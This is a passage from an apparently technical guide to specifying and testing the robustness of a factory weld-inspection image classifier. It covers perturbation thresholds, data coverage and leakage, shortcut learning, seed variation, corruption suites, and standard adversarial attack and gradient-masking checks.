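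The review could also raise a false alarm. Suppose that when nothing important is missing, which has a probability of 0.8, there is a 10% chance that the team spends 4 days investigating a condition that turns out not to matter. This adds an expected 0.8 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.32 days. The review therefore takes an expected total of 3.32 days and saves 4.9, so it is worth doing.

The result depends heavily on R. If late repair took only 5 days more than early repair, perhaps because a small heater could keep the lens dry, the saving would be 0.2 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.7 days, and the review would lose more time than it saved. The review breaks even when R is 3.32 ÷ 0.14, or about 24 days. With R at 35 days, it stops saving time overall once p, the probability of a fault, falls below about 14%, as it might if the factory had already run a similar classifier for years.

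R should be the difference between finding the fault now and finding it at the next check that would catch it. Comparing with discovery on the production line instead makes every early check look better. If the tests before release were certain to reveal the condensation problem, the team would avoid the 5 days of conversion and installation even without the review, so the review would save 30 days instead of 35. The review would still be worth doing, but its expected saving would fall to 4.2 days.

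Few teams will know p or d to within ten percentage points. They can still try a low and a high value for each and see whether the answer changes. If it does, records of past faults and repair times are probably the best way to improve the estimates.

### When severe harm changes the answer

The rule counts only the developer's working days, but users can bear more than half the cost of errors, as the NIST study found for ordinary software. In the version of the example where the review saves 0.7 days, the rule says to skip it because it requires 3.32 days. But if a missing condition has a 1 in 50 chance of letting through a crack that makes a tank leak, with damage equivalent to 2,000 working days, the review would also prevent expected damage equivalent to 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.02 × 2,000 = 5.6 days. That brings the total benefit to 6.3 days, so the team should do the review.

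An average fault is a poor guide here. Boehm and Basili cite an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. Converting harm into working days is also questionable if a leak could kill someone. It would be better to set a limit on acceptable risk first, then use the rule only to choose between checks that keep the system within that limit.

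### Why an early pass does not replace a later check

A passed check makes a fault less likely but does not rule it out. In the example, the probability that a condition is missing and the review overlooks it is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The probability that no condition is missing and the review raises no alarm is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. After a pass, the chance that a condition is missing is 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.72), or about 8%, down from 20% before the review. Repeating the same review would hardly be worthwhile, because 8% is below the break-even probability and the same people would probably overlook the same condition.

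A different kind of check is more promising. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch a median of about 60% of defects in ordinary software, and that reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defects. At the factory, a review of the domain could reveal that nobody had considered condensation, but only a test could show how the trained network responds to it.

Some faults arise only after the early checks. A conversion error can't occur before the conversion, and a lens that was clean at release may be scratched two years later. Developers may also struggle to predict such faults. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports that participants found it difficult to anticipate failures during development, and that one wanted a dashboard that would reveal failures before users complained. At the factory, the first sign of a failure could be a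 leaking tank.

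## Setting robustness requirements at the start

Nobody can check whether a network is robust enough until somebody has written down what it must withstand and how much performance it may lose. A team can do most of this at inception. The steps are:

1. State the intended use. The weld classifier picks out welds for an inspector to check. It doesn't certify that a tank is safe to fill, though a busy night shift might treat it that way, and AESIA recommends considering such foreseeable misuse too.
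2. Bound the domain by attributes.
3. List the perturbations, with the type of each, the range over which it varies and how strong it can get.
4. Choose a metric for each perturbation.
5. Set a threshold for each metric.
6. Record the reasons, so that somebody can question them later. "300 lux, because the meter showed 300 when two lamps failed last winter" is more useful than "300 lux".

### The weld classifier's requirements

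The factory's domain already has bounds on light, camera tilt and plate. The factory now adds the camera model and the share of the lens that dirt may cover. A domain can also include conditions where lower accuracy is acceptable. In the face-capture example from ISO (2023), the system should still detect half-profile faces, but with lower accuracy. Systems that accept any text are much harder to bound in this way.

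The team then lists six perturbations and gives each three levels, the first being the normal condition. All the figures are invented.

| Perturbation | Normal | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 600 lux | 450 lux | 300 lux |
| Glare (share of the seam hidden) | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Blur (width of the smear) | 0 pixels | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Rotation | 0° | 5° | 10° |
| Dirt (share of the lens covered) | 0% | 2% | 5% |
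| New camera | Current camera | Another of the same model | Successor model |

The successor model lies outside the domain, so testing it checks out-of-domain robustness. The draft ISO/IEC statistical standard requires the team to document which kind of robustness each assessment concerns.

Accuracy under normal conditions is 96%, and the factory accepts a drop of 3 points for each perturbation, which is stricter than the 5 points in the earlier example. The factory also sets a stability requirement that the labels of at most 1% of the test photographs (20 of 2,000) may change when the camera turns by up to 5 degrees.

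The second requirement can detect label changes that the first misses. The network mislabels 80 of the 2,000 photographs under normal conditions. If a small rotation corrected those 80 labels but made 80 others wrong, accuracy would stay at 96% even though 160 labels had changed. The label for each of those welds would then depend on the camera's angle. The factory can also count changed labels without knowing the correct ones, so it can use photographs that no inspector has examined.

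The team has to specify what the requirement counts. Suppose it tries ten small rotations of each photograph. It could count the share of all 20,000 rotated images whose label changes, or the share of photographs whose label changes under at least one rotation. These shares can differ enormously. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using 400 combinations of a degraded picture and a misspelled question for each question. For two Qwen models, it looked only at questions that had passed every test with one perturbation alone. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, but 26–29% of the questions failed at least one. The factory should count photographs, because it cares whether each weld gets a dependable label.

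### Finding perturbations that nobody has thought of

Chemical engineers have long used hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, to find what could go wrong in a system. A group of experts takes each part of the system in turn, applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to its properties, and asks what each deviation would mean. In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision. They divided the path from the light source to the algorithm into seven locations and combined 52 properties with 17 guide words. They chose HAZOP over fault tree analysis, which starts from one bad event and traces its causes, partly because HAZOP works even when the experts know little about the system at first.

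The resulting *CV-HAZOP Checklist* is public and has 947 entries. Under "more light sources than expected", it lists both overexposure and too few shadows. Missing shadows could matter a lot for welds, because a crack may be visible only as a thin shadow. Extra lamps could hide the crack even if the light level stayed well within the domain. None of the factory's six perturbations covers this case.

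The analysis took a year, so a factory would do better to start from the finished list and remove the entries that don't fit its purpose and domain. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Salay and colleagues used the list to select image changes from two software libraries. Of 50 changes, 45 matched a hazard, but they kept only the 31 that could vary continuously, then reduced these to eight by taking one change per hazard. If the factory also kept only continuous changes, it would drop the new camera, which doesn't come in degrees. Zendel and colleagues also found that six algorithms for judging depth did worse than their own average on the listed hazards. This suggests that the list contains difficult situations, but it can't show that the list is complete.

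Another way to search comes from automated driving, where engineers describe an operational design domain, meaning the conditions under which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. They usually consider the fixed surroundings, the environment and moving objects separately. At the factory, the fixed surroundings include the position of the lamps, and the environment includes fumes and humidity. Moving objects, such as an overhead crane that could cast a shadow along the seam, are easy to forget.

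Incident records can reveal conditions that experts overlook, even if the records come from somewhere other than the factory. The eye-disease models in the interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues failed because of dust, which could have alerted the factory to the risk of dust on its own lenses. But records are biased towards failures that somebody noticed, such as false alarms, which an inspector sees the same day. A missed crack goes unnoticed unless the tank leaks.

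Operators and maintenance staff know about conditions that never became incidents, such as a flickering lamp that someone always taps to steady it. The team should ask them what they routinely work around, because the network won't be able to make the same adjustments.

### Choosing a threshold

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to work back from the most harm that is acceptable. Suppose the factory makes 10,000 welds a month, of which 100 are cracked. A later pressure test catches nine out of ten cracks that the network misses, and the managers decide that at most one cracked weld a month may leave the factory. The network may therefore miss 10 of the 100 cracks. It misses 4% under normal conditions, so its miss rate may rise by 6 percentage points. Half the test photographs show cracks, so that rise would lower accuracy by 3 points if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

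That last condition is a weakness, because a network that raised no false alarms in dim light could miss 14% of the cracks and still score 93%. The factory should therefore also limit the miss rate to 10%.

The calculation treats each perturbation as if it lasted all month, even one that occurs on only one day in ten, because a limit on the monthly average would be far too lax. If the network missed 4% of the cracks on the other days, it could miss 64% on the bad days, a rate few managers would knowingly accept, and still average 10% for the month.

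Human performance can serve as a threshold when people already do the task. Hu and colleagues altered photographs in eight ways, showed them to about 2,000 people for a fifth of a second each, and asked whether they contained a car. For each type of change, the researchers looked for the severity at which people's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. Up to that severity, the network's accuracy wasn't allowed to fall at all. ResNet50, a widely used image network, failed this demanding standard for random noise. Its accuracy fell by less than half a point on average, but the test could not rule out a real drop with 95% confidence.

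The factory could run the same experiment with its inspectors, but it would have to show them each photograph for longer than a fifth of a second. Inspectors can look at a weld for as long as they like, so such a short viewing time would make the range too narrow. Using only five inspectors could make it too wide, because a small group might not show a statistically significant drop until the photographs were very poor. The factory also can't reuse a range measured on other photographs, because tolerance can differ between collections. On a scale of visual change from 0 to 1, people tolerated frost up to 0.84 on one collection but only 0.61 on another with much lower resolution.

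A third option is to require the network to do at least as well as the system it replaces. The team should then compare the two systems' performance under the perturbation rather than how much each one's performance drops. An old camera program that scored 88% in normal light and 87% in dim light would drop only 1 point, but a network that fell from 96% to 93% would still be better in both conditions. However, the old system may not have been good enough. Staff may also have learned to compensate for its mistakes, and the network will make different ones.

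### When no threshold can be justified yet

Sometimes there is no old system, and nobody knows how much harm an error would do. If the team sets no threshold at inception, the ISO/IEC draft requires it to set one during design and development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". AESIA also accepts that developers may set threshold values during development, and says they must then validate the model on specific data.

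This is sensible, since a number invented at inception could be worse than none. But the team may be tempted to set a threshold that the system already meets. If the first prototype loses 7 points in dim light, for example, the team can set the threshold at 8. The draft's rule that the threshold must precede the assessment doesn't prevent this, because the team can call the first measurement a baseline evaluation and the second one the assessment. The clause also leaves open whether the baseline means performance under normal conditions or under the perturbation itself. Performance under normal conditions would reveal much less about the result.

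The team can limit the damage by deciding at inception how it will set the threshold. For example, it could specify that the accepted drop will equal the inspectors' drop on the same photographs, up to a maximum of 5 points. Under this rule, if the inspectors lose 3 points, a prototype that loses 7 fails. The team should measure the baseline on photographs that it won't use in the final test, and someone outside the development team should approve the threshold before that test.

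### Combinations of perturbations

Perturbations often occur together. Welding fumes, for instance, both dim the light and dirty the lens. Six perturbations with three levels each, including the normal level, give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Of these, one is the normal condition, 12 contain a single perturbation, 60 contain two and 656 contain three or more. With six levels each, there would be 46,656 combinations.

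Testing all 729 combinations is manageable if software can imitate every perturbation. The 2,000 photographs would become about 1.5 million, which a computer could label in roughly eight hours at 50 images a second. But if the team has to smear real dirt on the lens and photograph the welds again, at half a day per combination, it would need about 365 working days.

A pairwise design reduces the number of tests by covering several pairs of settings at once. The six perturbations form 15 pairs, each with nine combinations of levels, which makes 135 pairs of settings. Each test covers 15 of them, and a standard design covers all 135 in 18 tests, so the photography would take nine days. Statisticians call such a set of tests a covering array, and *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists several programs that can generate one, including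 ACTS and PICT.

The design can miss faults that occur only when three or more particular conditions combine. There are 540 ways to set three of the six perturbations, and 18 tests can cover at most 360 of them. If the network fails only when dim light, blur and dirt are all severe, the tests may miss the failure. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) says the method assumes that most failures involve only a few perturbations. This assumption comes from software testing and may not hold for neural networks.

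With 25 tests per question, Wan and Wang's pairwise designs found only 53–57% of the questions that the Qwen models failed in at least one of the 400 combinations. Testing the most severe combinations first found 65–68%, and an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. The 53–57% can't be used to estimate what share of faults the factory would miss, because Wan and Wang's designs treated a perturbation's type and strength as separate factors. A failure that needed a certain blur and a certain spelling error could therefore depend on four factors. In the factory's design, each perturbation is one factor, so the same failure would depend on two, and the design covers every pair of settings.

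Testing only the worst cases can miss failures too. For the Qwen models, 11–14% of the questions that passed all 25 of the most severe combinations failed a milder one. In one case, slight blur and a moderate spelling change were harmless on their own, but together they changed the answer from "black" to "brown". The test set-up may explain some of these missed failures, because the stronger spelling changes could affect different letters from the weaker ones. Worst-case testing might miss fewer failures for perturbations such as dimming, where a stronger version is more of the same change.

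Even perturbations that don't interact can together cause a serious loss of accuracy. If each one alone reduces accuracy from 96% to 93%, it preserves 93 ÷ 96, or about 97%, of the correct labels. Six independent perturbations would leave accuracy at 0.96 × (0.93 ÷ 0.96)⁶, or about 79%. Each perturbation would meet its own threshold, but the network would be useless when all six occurred together, so the factory needs a separate limit for combinations. The miss rate of 10% is a natural choice for that limit, since a missed crack does the same harm whatever caused the miss.

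Arif and colleagues use this kind of multiplication to predict the results for pairs of perturbations, then compare the predictions with measured results to test whether the perturbations are independent. Where perturbations interact, they train a second model on the results for one and two perturbations to predict the rest. On five image and language tasks, this saved 60–80% of the computation, with an overall error below 7%. The predictions are too coarse to tell whether a drop is more or less than 3 points, but the factory could use them to choose which combinations of three to photograph first.

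### Requirements that conflict

A network that looks for cracks in photographs must ignore noise and react to cracks. A crack can change the image less than noise does. We can measure the distance between two images as the square root of the summed squared changes in their pixels. In a grey photograph with a million pixels, noise that shifts every pixel by 2 grey levels moves the image by √(1,000,000 × 2²) = 2,000. A hairline crack that darkens 200 pixels by 40 levels moves it by only √(200 × 40²), or about 566. A requirement that the label stay the same for every change up to a distance of 2,000 would force the network to overlook the crack.

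The factory can avoid this by describing the perturbation more precisely. A requirement that covers only changes of at most 2 levels in any pixel includes the noise and excludes this crack. A very faint crack could still fall within the limit, so an inspector should look at examples near the limit. The 2023 standard recommends stability requirements where the expected answer is known to be similar, and that condition must hold for every image the requirement covers.

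More generally, making a network more robust can make it less accurate under normal conditions. This could explain why, in the earlier comparison, one network's accuracy fell from 96% to 89% in dim light and its rival's only from 93% to 91%. Perhaps cracked welds often have a faint tint that disappears in dim light, and only the first network uses it. Neither network is good enough. The first drops by 7 points, more than the accepted 3. The second drops by only 2, but its 91% is below the 93% that the factory's calculation of harm requires. The requirements should therefore include a minimum accuracy under each perturbation as well as a maximum drop.

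It is unclear how often this trade-off is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) proved that it exists in a simple artificial problem, where the most accurate classifier relies on many weak clues that an attacker can easily reverse. But *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (Yang et al., 2020) found that images of different classes in several common collections differ enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. It attributed the loss of accuracy to the training methods. Both papers concern adversarial inputs, so they provide little evidence about dim light, where adding dim photographs to the training data might well improve robustness without reducing accuracy. The factory shouldn't lower its accuracy requirement in advance on the assumption that robustness will reduce accuracy. If prototypes show that the system can't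 meet both requirements, the managers can decide which to relax and record why.

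## Checking data and prototypes during development

Once the requirements are written, the developer can check whether the photographs are good enough to train and test a network. It makes sense to do this first, because it doesn't require a network and a fault in the data can distort every later result.

### Coverage, missing readings and wrong labels

The draft statistical standard requires developers to describe their data at this stage. ISO/IEC suggests recording the normal range of each attribute, its expected distribution, and any missing values or noise. For the weld classifier, the description starts with counting the photographs in each part of the domain. The table gives invented counts for the 20,000 training photographs.

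| Light level | Plate 3–6 mm | Plate 6–9 mm | Plate 9–12 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300–500 lux | 2,900 | 1,080 | 20 |
| 500–800 lux | 5,100 | 3,400 | 1,500 |
| 800–1,000 lux | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |

Only 20 photographs show thick plate in dim light, even though 4,000 were taken in dim light and 3,020 show thick plate. If one in ten of those 20 shows a crack, the network has two examples of a crack in these conditions to learn from.

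Real collections can be just as uneven. *Deep Learning Based Steel Pipe Weld Defect Detection* (2021) used 3,408 X-ray images of eight types of defect, including 1,339 images of blowholes, 119 of cracks and only 35 of undercut, a groove along the edge of a weld. The researchers added altered copies, which brought the number of undercut images to 315. Training on such copies can help a network ignore the alterations, but the copies contain no new grooves. *MLEAP final deliverable*, a report for the European aviation safety agency (EASA), offers a grid to help developers choose methods for checking coverage.

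Missing readings also need attention, because they may not be missing at random. Suppose 600 photographs have no light reading because the meter shares a circuit with two of the lamps and fails when they do. If the developer discards those photographs, the collection loses many of its dimmest images. Comparing the average brightness of the 600 photographs with that of the rest would reveal the problem.

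Wrong labels can make the measured accuracy too high or too low. The network agrees with the inspectors' labels on 1,920 of the 2,000 test photographs, or 96%. If 40 labels are wrong, its true accuracy could be as high as 98%, if it classified all 40 of those photographs correctly, or as low as 94%, if it repeated all 40 mistakes. That 4-point range is larger than the 3-point drop the factory allows. Errors on this scale are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets.

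Rechecking only the photographs on which the network and the inspectors disagree finds many errors with little work, but it misses the mistakes they share, so every correction raises the network's score. The factory should also have a second inspector relabel a random sample without seeing the first label. For *Quality Assurance of Weld Seams Using Laser Triangulation Imaging* (2022), a committee of five welding professionals labelled all 616 scans, including those in the test set. Doing the same for 22,000 photographs would take 110,000 judgements, so the factory might use a committee only for the test set.

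### Photographs of the same weld in both sets

A test shows how well the network handles new welds only if the test welds are new. Leakage occurs when information about the test data is available during training. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026), a comparison of networks that classify brain scans, lists three main forms in image classification: near-identical images in the training and test sets, different images of the same patient in both sets, and the use of test data to choose or tune a model.

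Suppose the camera took five photographs of each weld, and the developer drew the 2,000 test photographs at random from all 22,000. Each of the other four photographs of a test weld then has about a 10 in 11 chance of being in the training set, and the chance that none of the four is in it is about (1/11)⁴, or 1 in 14,641. Almost every test photograph would show a weld that the network had trained on, so the network could score well by recognising each weld's pattern of ripples.

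Jahan, Esha and colleagues (2026), in *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?*, measured how much scores change when test objects also appear in the training set. They took 4,160 photographs of 172 objects, such as syringes and potato peels. A random split put images of 155 objects in both the training and the test set. They then repeated the experiment but kept all photographs of each object in the same set, so that every test object was new. The scores below account for both missed items and false alarms and are averaged over 23 classes, with a maximum of 100.

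| Network | Random split | New objects only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small custom network, trained from scratch | 96.9 | 81.4 | 15.4 |
| MobileNetV3-L, trained from scratch | 98.2 | 79.5 | 18.7 |
| MobileNetV3-L, pretrained | 100.0 | 97.9 | 2.1 |

Under the random split, the network pretrained on a large general collection of images seemed only slightly better than the same design trained from scratch, but on new objects it was 18 points better. The networks trained from scratch also missed 11–13% of the medical waste among new objects. Each class had only 5 to 10 objects, so the exact figures could differ in a larger collection, but the random split would clearly have misled anyone choosing between these networks.

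Leakage doesn't always inflate a score. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) found that 28.8% of the test scans in a popular brain-tumour collection had a near-duplicate in the training set, but removing those scans left the average score almost unchanged. By contrast, *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), which studied collections of malicious software converted to images, found that removing near-duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 points on four collections with substantial leakage. Accuracy did not fall measurably on two collections with little or no leakage.

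This second result doesn't show that the test was sound. The researchers could trace 201 of the 1,600 test scans to a patient, and 192 of those 201 came from patients who also had scans in the training set. Removing near-duplicates doesn't solve that problem, because two slices through the same tumour can look quite different. It also wouldn't help the factory much if its five photographs of each weld were taken from different angles.

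Searching for near-duplicates is still worthwhile when a collection has no record of what each image shows. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) searched for each image's nearest neighbours and found images shared between the training and test sets of every collection it analysed. The search can produce false matches when the images all look alike. Vangala and colleagues tried a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image's light and dark areas, and it flagged 93% of a chest X-ray test set in which stricter checks found no duplicates. Weld photographs would probably cause the same problem.

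It is much easier to record a weld number with each photograph and keep all photographs of a weld in the same set. For video, the developer should keep each recording in one set, because *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) warns that consecutive frames can also cause leakage.

Whether to separate training and test data by weld or by a larger unit, such as a tank, depends on what will be new to the system in use. Welds on the same tank share a welder and a batch of steel, so separating by tank gives a more realistic test. If the factory plans to install the system at a second site, it needs photographs from that site. When Jahan and colleagues tested their pretrained networks on waste images from another city, accuracy was 15 to 22 percentage points lower than on new objects from their own collection.

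### Which features the network has learned to recognise

Once the developer has a prototype, they can run two design-stage checks listed in ISO's formal-methods standard: identifying the features the network recognises, and checking whether the classes are separable. AESIA includes both in its guide.

The first check often begins with an attribution method, which estimates how much each pixel influenced the label. The developer marks the seam in a sample of photographs and calculates what share of the influence lies outside it. A large share on chalk marks, clamps or the edge of the image indicates a possible fault. ISO suggests that, once experts have decided what is acceptable, their decision be turned into an automated test. For example, the factory could require at least 80% of the influence to lie within a centimetre of the seam.

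An attribution map is only an estimate, so the developer should also change the suspected feature and check whether the output changes. If the feature is chalk, staff can photograph the same weld with and without a chalk mark. ISO/IEC calls such images a minimal pair because only one thing differs between them. If the label changes from "sound" to "cracked" when the chalk appears, the network is relying on chalk.

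Another test is to cover the seam in every photograph. Half the test photographs show cracks, so a network with no other clue should get about 50% right. If it still gets 80%, it is using clues outside the seam. A score of 50% is less conclusive, because the covering could disrupt a network that normally uses the background.

### Shortcut learning

A network that uses the chalk has learned a shortcut, a cue that merely accompanies the correct answer.

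In the brain-tumour collection, almost all the tumour-free scans came from one source, while the tumour scans came from others. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model to detect tumours from file properties alone, such as image size and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet50, which used the scans themselves. ResNet50 couldn't read the file properties, so this doesn't prove that it used the same shortcut. But its score is weak evidence that it can recognise tumours, because the file properties predict the presence of a tumour almost as well.

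In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) combined X-rays from two hospital systems. About 34% of the patients had pneumonia in one and about 1% in the other, so an X-ray's source was a good clue to the diagnosis. A network could identify the source in more than 99.9% of cases. A network trained on the combined X-rays to detect pneumonia performed considerably worse at a third hospital system. Relying on the source would cause such a drop, though differences between patients could explain part of it.

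The factory can repeat the file-property test in an afternoon. The developer trains a simple model on file properties such as the time, camera number and file size, then checks whether it can predict the labels in the test set. Suppose it gets 85% right because inspectors took extra photographs of cracked welds with a better camera. The best remedy is to photograph sound welds with that camera too, so that the choice of camera no longer predicts the label.

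### Whether the classes are separable

The second design-stage check is whether the required stability is possible. Suppose a sound weld and a cracked one produce photographs a distance D apart, and the factory requires the label to stay the same for every change up to ε. If ε is at least D/2, the image halfway between the two photographs lies within ε of both. To meet the requirement and label both photographs correctly, a network would have to label that image both "sound" and "cracked", which is impossible.

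The hairline crack from the earlier example moves an image by a distance of about 566, so ε would have to be below 283. The limit of 2 grey levels per pixel avoids this problem.

To run the check, the developer finds the photograph of a sound weld that is closest to each photograph of a cracked one, and has an inspector look at the closest pairs. Two nearly identical photographs with opposite labels may reveal a labelling error. If both labels are correct, the camera may not be capturing the difference, perhaps because its resolution is too low or the crack is below the surface, and retraining can't fix that. Even if the closest pairs differ widely, the model may still fail, because moving the camera slightly changes many pixels without changing the weld.

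Even if the photographs are far enough apart, the trained network may place its boundary too close to some of them. The draft standard describes a way to estimate this distance. The developer measures how steeply the network's scores change at many points around a photograph, then uses extreme value statistics to estimate the steepest slope nearby. If "sound" scores 0.9 and "cracked" scores 0.1, the gap is 0.8. With a steepest slope of 0.001 per unit of distance, the label can't change within 0.8 ÷ 0.001 = 800 units. But if the samples missed a slope of 0.004, the guaranteed distance is only 200 units.

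### Why one trained network is not enough

Two networks can have the same data, design and test accuracy but very different robustness. Training begins with random weights and presents the photographs in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and changing it produces a different network.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet50 that differed only in their random seed. The copies had almost identical accuracy on the ordinary test set, but their accuracy varied much more on some kinds of altered image, particularly pixelated ones. Networks that detect eye disease showed a similar pattern, with accuracy varying more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. The researchers call the cause underspecification, meaning that many different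 networks fit the training data equally well and the ordinary test does not favour the robust ones.

Developers should therefore train several networks and compare them under the perturbations specified in the requirements. These invented results show accuracy for five seeds.

| Seed | Normal | Dim light, 300 lux | Severe blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.1% | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| B | 95.9% | 88.7% | 93.5% |
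| C | 96.0% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| D | 96.2% | 91.0% | 87.9% |
| E | 95.9% | 92.6% | 91.8% |

A developer who looked only at normal accuracy would pick D, whose accuracy falls by more than the accepted 3 points in both dim light and blur. Only C meets both limits. Since C is the best of five, its result may be partly due to chance in these photographs, so the developer should confirm it on new ones.

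The results also matter for retraining. If four seeds out of five fail, the next version will probably fail too unless the developer again trains several networks or fixes the cause. Five seeds can still miss a problem. If a fifth of all seeds produced a badly brittle network, the probability of finding at least one in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. AESIA also suggests considering ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. This could reduce the effect of differences between seeds, but it won't help if every network learned to look for chalk.

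### Cheap tests on a prototype

A corruption suite is a ready-made set of image changes. The best-known one comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 main corruptions, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, each at five strengths. The factory could keep blur, brightness and compression, and leave out snow. A developer who trains on these corruptions should test on others too, because a good score on the training corruptions may only mean that the network has learned those particular effects.

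A developer can run simpler perturbation tests without a suite, for example by rotating each photograph two degrees or shifting it a few pixels and counting how many predicted labels change.

Software can be poor at imitating some conditions. Darkening a bright photograph doesn't add the grain of one taken in dim light or remove the shadows that disappear when a lamp fails. Jahan and colleagues found that two pretrained networks lost only 1.3 to 2.7 points under strong compression and low resolution, far less than they lost on images from another city. The factory should therefore photograph perhaps a hundred welds under dim lamps and check that performance drops by a similar amount on the real and simulated images.

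A first adversarial attack is also cheap if the developer has access to the network's weights. The fast gradient sign method, one of those ISO/IEC lists, changes the photograph x in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and its gradient ∇L shows which way to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The attack moves every pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the allowed limit whenever a step exceeds it. If either attack changes the label without changing what an inspector would see, the developer has found a real weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the network is robust.

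### How gradient masking makes weak attacks look reassuring

Both attacks rely on the gradient to find a harmful change. Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradient is useless to the attack even though harmful changes exist. Suppose the developer rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network processes it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. An attacker who calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there may still succeed.

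Researchers have repeatedly mistaken masking for robustness. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's confidence scores, reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5% in one experiment. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) developed stronger attacks that succeeded every time against networks with this defence.

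The problem was widespread. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 more defences, even though most of the papers proposing them had tried to test against attacks designed for the defence.

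Standard collections of stronger attacks have since made routine tests more reliable. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, into AutoAttack. For all but one of more than 50 published models, it found lower robustness than the original papers had reported. But no fixed collection can cover every defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

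Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that it is often hard even to define a successful attack on a language model. The weld classifier is easier to assess in this respect because it outputs only a label.

Some warning signs of masking are easy to check:

- The single-step attack succeeds more often than the attack with many steps.
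- Random changes within the same limit find failures that the gradient attack missed.
- The attack still fails when the developer removes the limit on its size. With no limit, it could replace a cracked weld with a sound one, so it should always succeed.

The ISO/IEC draft doesn't require any of these checks in its short passage on adversarial robustness. It allows a developer to use the single-step method and report the error rate. For a prototype, the factory should at least run a many-step attack from several random starting points and one attack that doesn't use gradients. The factory should also record the number of steps and the size limit with the result, because a claim that the network resisted an attack means little without them.

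### Deciding what to do with the prototype

At the end of prototyping, the team has four main options, and the pattern of failures usually suggests which to choose.

| Finding | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| The network meets every limit with some margin, and most other seeds do too | Continue |
| Failures occur mainly in conditions with few training photographs | Collect data |
| Failures occur in well-covered conditions, or seeds differ widely | Change the model or its training |
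| Inspectors can't see the crack in the photographs either | Narrow the domain or change the camera |

Before paying for more photographs, the developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the existing ones. If accuracy in dim light rises from 84% to 87% to 90%, more data will probably help. If accuracy is 90% with both the half and the full set, another approach is more promising. New photographs should show new welds, because the study of malicious software found that accuracy depended on the number of distinct groups of images in the training set and that adding duplicates didn't help.

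If the model has to change, starting with a pretrained network may help more than redesigning a small one. In a pilot by Jahan and colleagues, a custom network trained from scratch scored 70.8 on new objects, while a pretrained network scored 90.2. Adding the custom network's special components to the pretrained one changed its score by −2.9 or +0.9 points, depending on the training method. These were single runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

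Narrowing the domain is sensible if staff can recognise the excluded cases before the network labels them. The factory could exclude plate thicker than 10 millimetres and send those welds straight to an inspector, because the thickness is on every order. It couldn't exclude "welds that are difficult for the network", since nobody would know which those were. The managers also need to know how many welds the exclusion affects. If it covers a third of production, the inspectors may not have time to check them all.

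Prototype tests can also reveal perturbations missing from the requirements. For example, the network might mislabel welds coated with a shiny anti-spatter spray. ISO/IEC requires the team to define a threshold for any new risk it finds during development. Before testing again, the team should describe the range of spray coverage, from none to the thickest coat welders use, and apply the existing limits of a 3-point drop and a 10% miss rate unless it has a reason to choose others.

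The tests of combined perturbations also have to include the new one. The standard 18-test design has room for a seventh perturbation with three levels, so adding the spray requires a new test plan but no extra tests. The photographs that revealed the problem can go into the training set, but the formal acceptance tests will need photographs of other sprayed welds.

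## Testing robustness statistically before release

After prototype tests have helped a developer choose a network, tests before release check whether that network, with its weights fixed, meets the requirements. The factory chose network C for the weld classifier and now has to test it on welds that were not used to select it. The weld figures in this section are again invented.

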